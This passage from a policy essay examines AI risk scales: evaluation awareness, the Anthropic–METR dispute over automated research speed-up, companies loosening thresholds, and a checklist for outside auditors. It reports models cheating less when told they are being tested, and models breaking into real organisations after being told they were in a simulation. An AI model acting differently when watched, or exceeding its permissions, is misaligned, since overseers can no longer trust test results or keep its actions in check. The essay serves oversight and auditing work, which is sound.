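Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and this sometimes changes their behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic found signs of this in a larger share of its audits of Mythos 5.2 than of earlier models. The company looked inside the model for evidence that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. But it gave little indication of how the behaviour changed, or by how much, so readers can't tell how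 far to discount a good result.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment in which Fable 5.2 cheated much less on a task when told that the task was measuring its behaviour. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. The experiment covered only one task, but this pattern would make a behavioural trigger fire too late, because the model would behave better when it knew it was being tested.

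Conversely, a model that mistakes a live system for a test may take risks it would otherwise avoid. This may have happened when Anthropic's models broke into real organisations after being told they were in a simulation.

An auditor can check for both errors by comparing test results with logs of real use. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 1% of tests but in 3% of comparable real tasks. The tests then understate the rate threefold, so the trigger should be set at a third of its current level. This method works only for behaviour that shows up in logs, so it can't reveal an ability that a model has never used.

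### Assessors who disagree

The best-documented dispute over whether a model has crossed a tier concerns Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report put the catastrophic risk from its models automating research at "very low". METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, and explained why in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR published the review in May, along with an updated version that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make.

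By August the argument was about whether AI had doubled the rate of progress, which is one way to cross the threshold. Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also called exceeding 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

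The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. METR's range for the speed-up was about 1.3 to 3. A company that used the upper end of the range would have treated the threshold as crossed in August.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The same week, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that Anthropic already had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Days later, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold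 either, but Mowshowitz strongly disputes this.

Almost four months passed between 15 July and METR's review. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, capabilities roughly doubled while it was undecided whether the threshold had been crossed. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low, so treating the threshold as crossed need not have implied an emergency. An early-warning tier should be crossed while the risk is still low, which would have been a good reason to declare the crossing early and impose only light duties.

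Outsiders can't settle the dispute because they can't see the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate concern. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list the evidence it could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have produced agreement. A scale therefore needs a rule for cases where assessors disagree. One option is to treat a tier as reached whenever a qualified outside assessor finds it plausible that it has been, at least for light duties such as notification and extra tests.

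A trigger based on researchers' output would also have helped, because it could fire much earlier than one based on overall progress. In Cotra's simple model, progress depends on computing power and better algorithms, and finding better algorithms takes both researchers' output and experiments. If computing power and algorithms each normally provide half of all progress, and AI triples researchers' output, algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast (the square root of 3) and overall progress speeds up by only 37%. Doubling overall progress would take a ninefold increase in researchers' output. A trigger based on output would need better data than staff opinion, though, since the figure of about 12 that Cotra cites for Anthropic comes from informal reports by its employees.

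### Thresholds that change as models approach

Companies have rewritten their scales several times since early 2025, sometimes shortly before a tier applied.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them | Looser |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more kinds of insider from the thieves its third-level security must stop | Looser |
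| 22 September 2025 | Google narrows its critical levels to the most serious threats, but adds one for manipulation and reviews large internal uses | Mixed |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic limits its firm commitment to pause to certain situations | Looser |
| 17 April 2026 | Google adds tracked levels below some of its critical ones | Stricter |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic specifies that steady or slowing progress does not cross its automated research threshold | Narrower |

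The May 2025 change had the most awkward timing, because it came eight days before Anthropic first applied its security standard. Until then, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, according to Anthropic's list of revisions.

The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the standard to avoid failing it. Stopping a skilled insider is very hard, and the company may have decided that the old wording promised too much. But a company that learns this only days before a deadline started preparing too late, which lower tiers are supposed to prevent.

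The February 2026 change went further because it weakened the original promise to pause if protections were inadequate. GovAI thinks that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are fair, but an abandoned commitment is still a failure in an audit, even if the company is honest about it.

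Adding detail doesn't always loosen a threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz compares the old and new definitions and shows that more specific statements have replaced simple ones, which can make a threshold easier to test. Flynn and colleagues describe Google's two revisions, both of which added new levels.

An auditor can check whether a change to a tier's wording corrects the tier or loosens it by applying the old and new wordings to the same models. If the old wording would have triggered a duty and the new one doesn't, the company should have to show that the danger is smaller than it had thought. Until it does, the auditor should grade the model by the wording in force when the company first had reason to think the tier was close.

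### A checklist for outsiders

Someone without access to a company's private data can still judge much of its risk scale from the company's published framework, its list of revisions and the reports it issues with each model.

1. **Result:** Does each tier state what test result or event would trigger it?
2. **Room at the top:** Is there at least one tier that no current model has reached, with a test that the best model does not nearly ace?
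3. **Timing:** Does the company forecast when it will reach the next tier, and is that later than the date its slowest safeguard will be ready?
4. **Testing:** Does it test often enough to catch a jump? METR's template calls for light tests at every doubling of effective compute, and before a model gets new tools or new groups of users.
5. **Doubt:** If the evidence is unclear, does the company treat the tier as reached?
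6. **Real use:** Does it compare behaviour in tests with behaviour at work, and check that safeguards still function months after launch?
7. **Outside view:** Can an independent assessor publish a disagreement and disclose what the company redacted?
8. **Revisions:** Does the company date and explain every change of wording, and would the old wording have triggered a duty that the new one doesn't?
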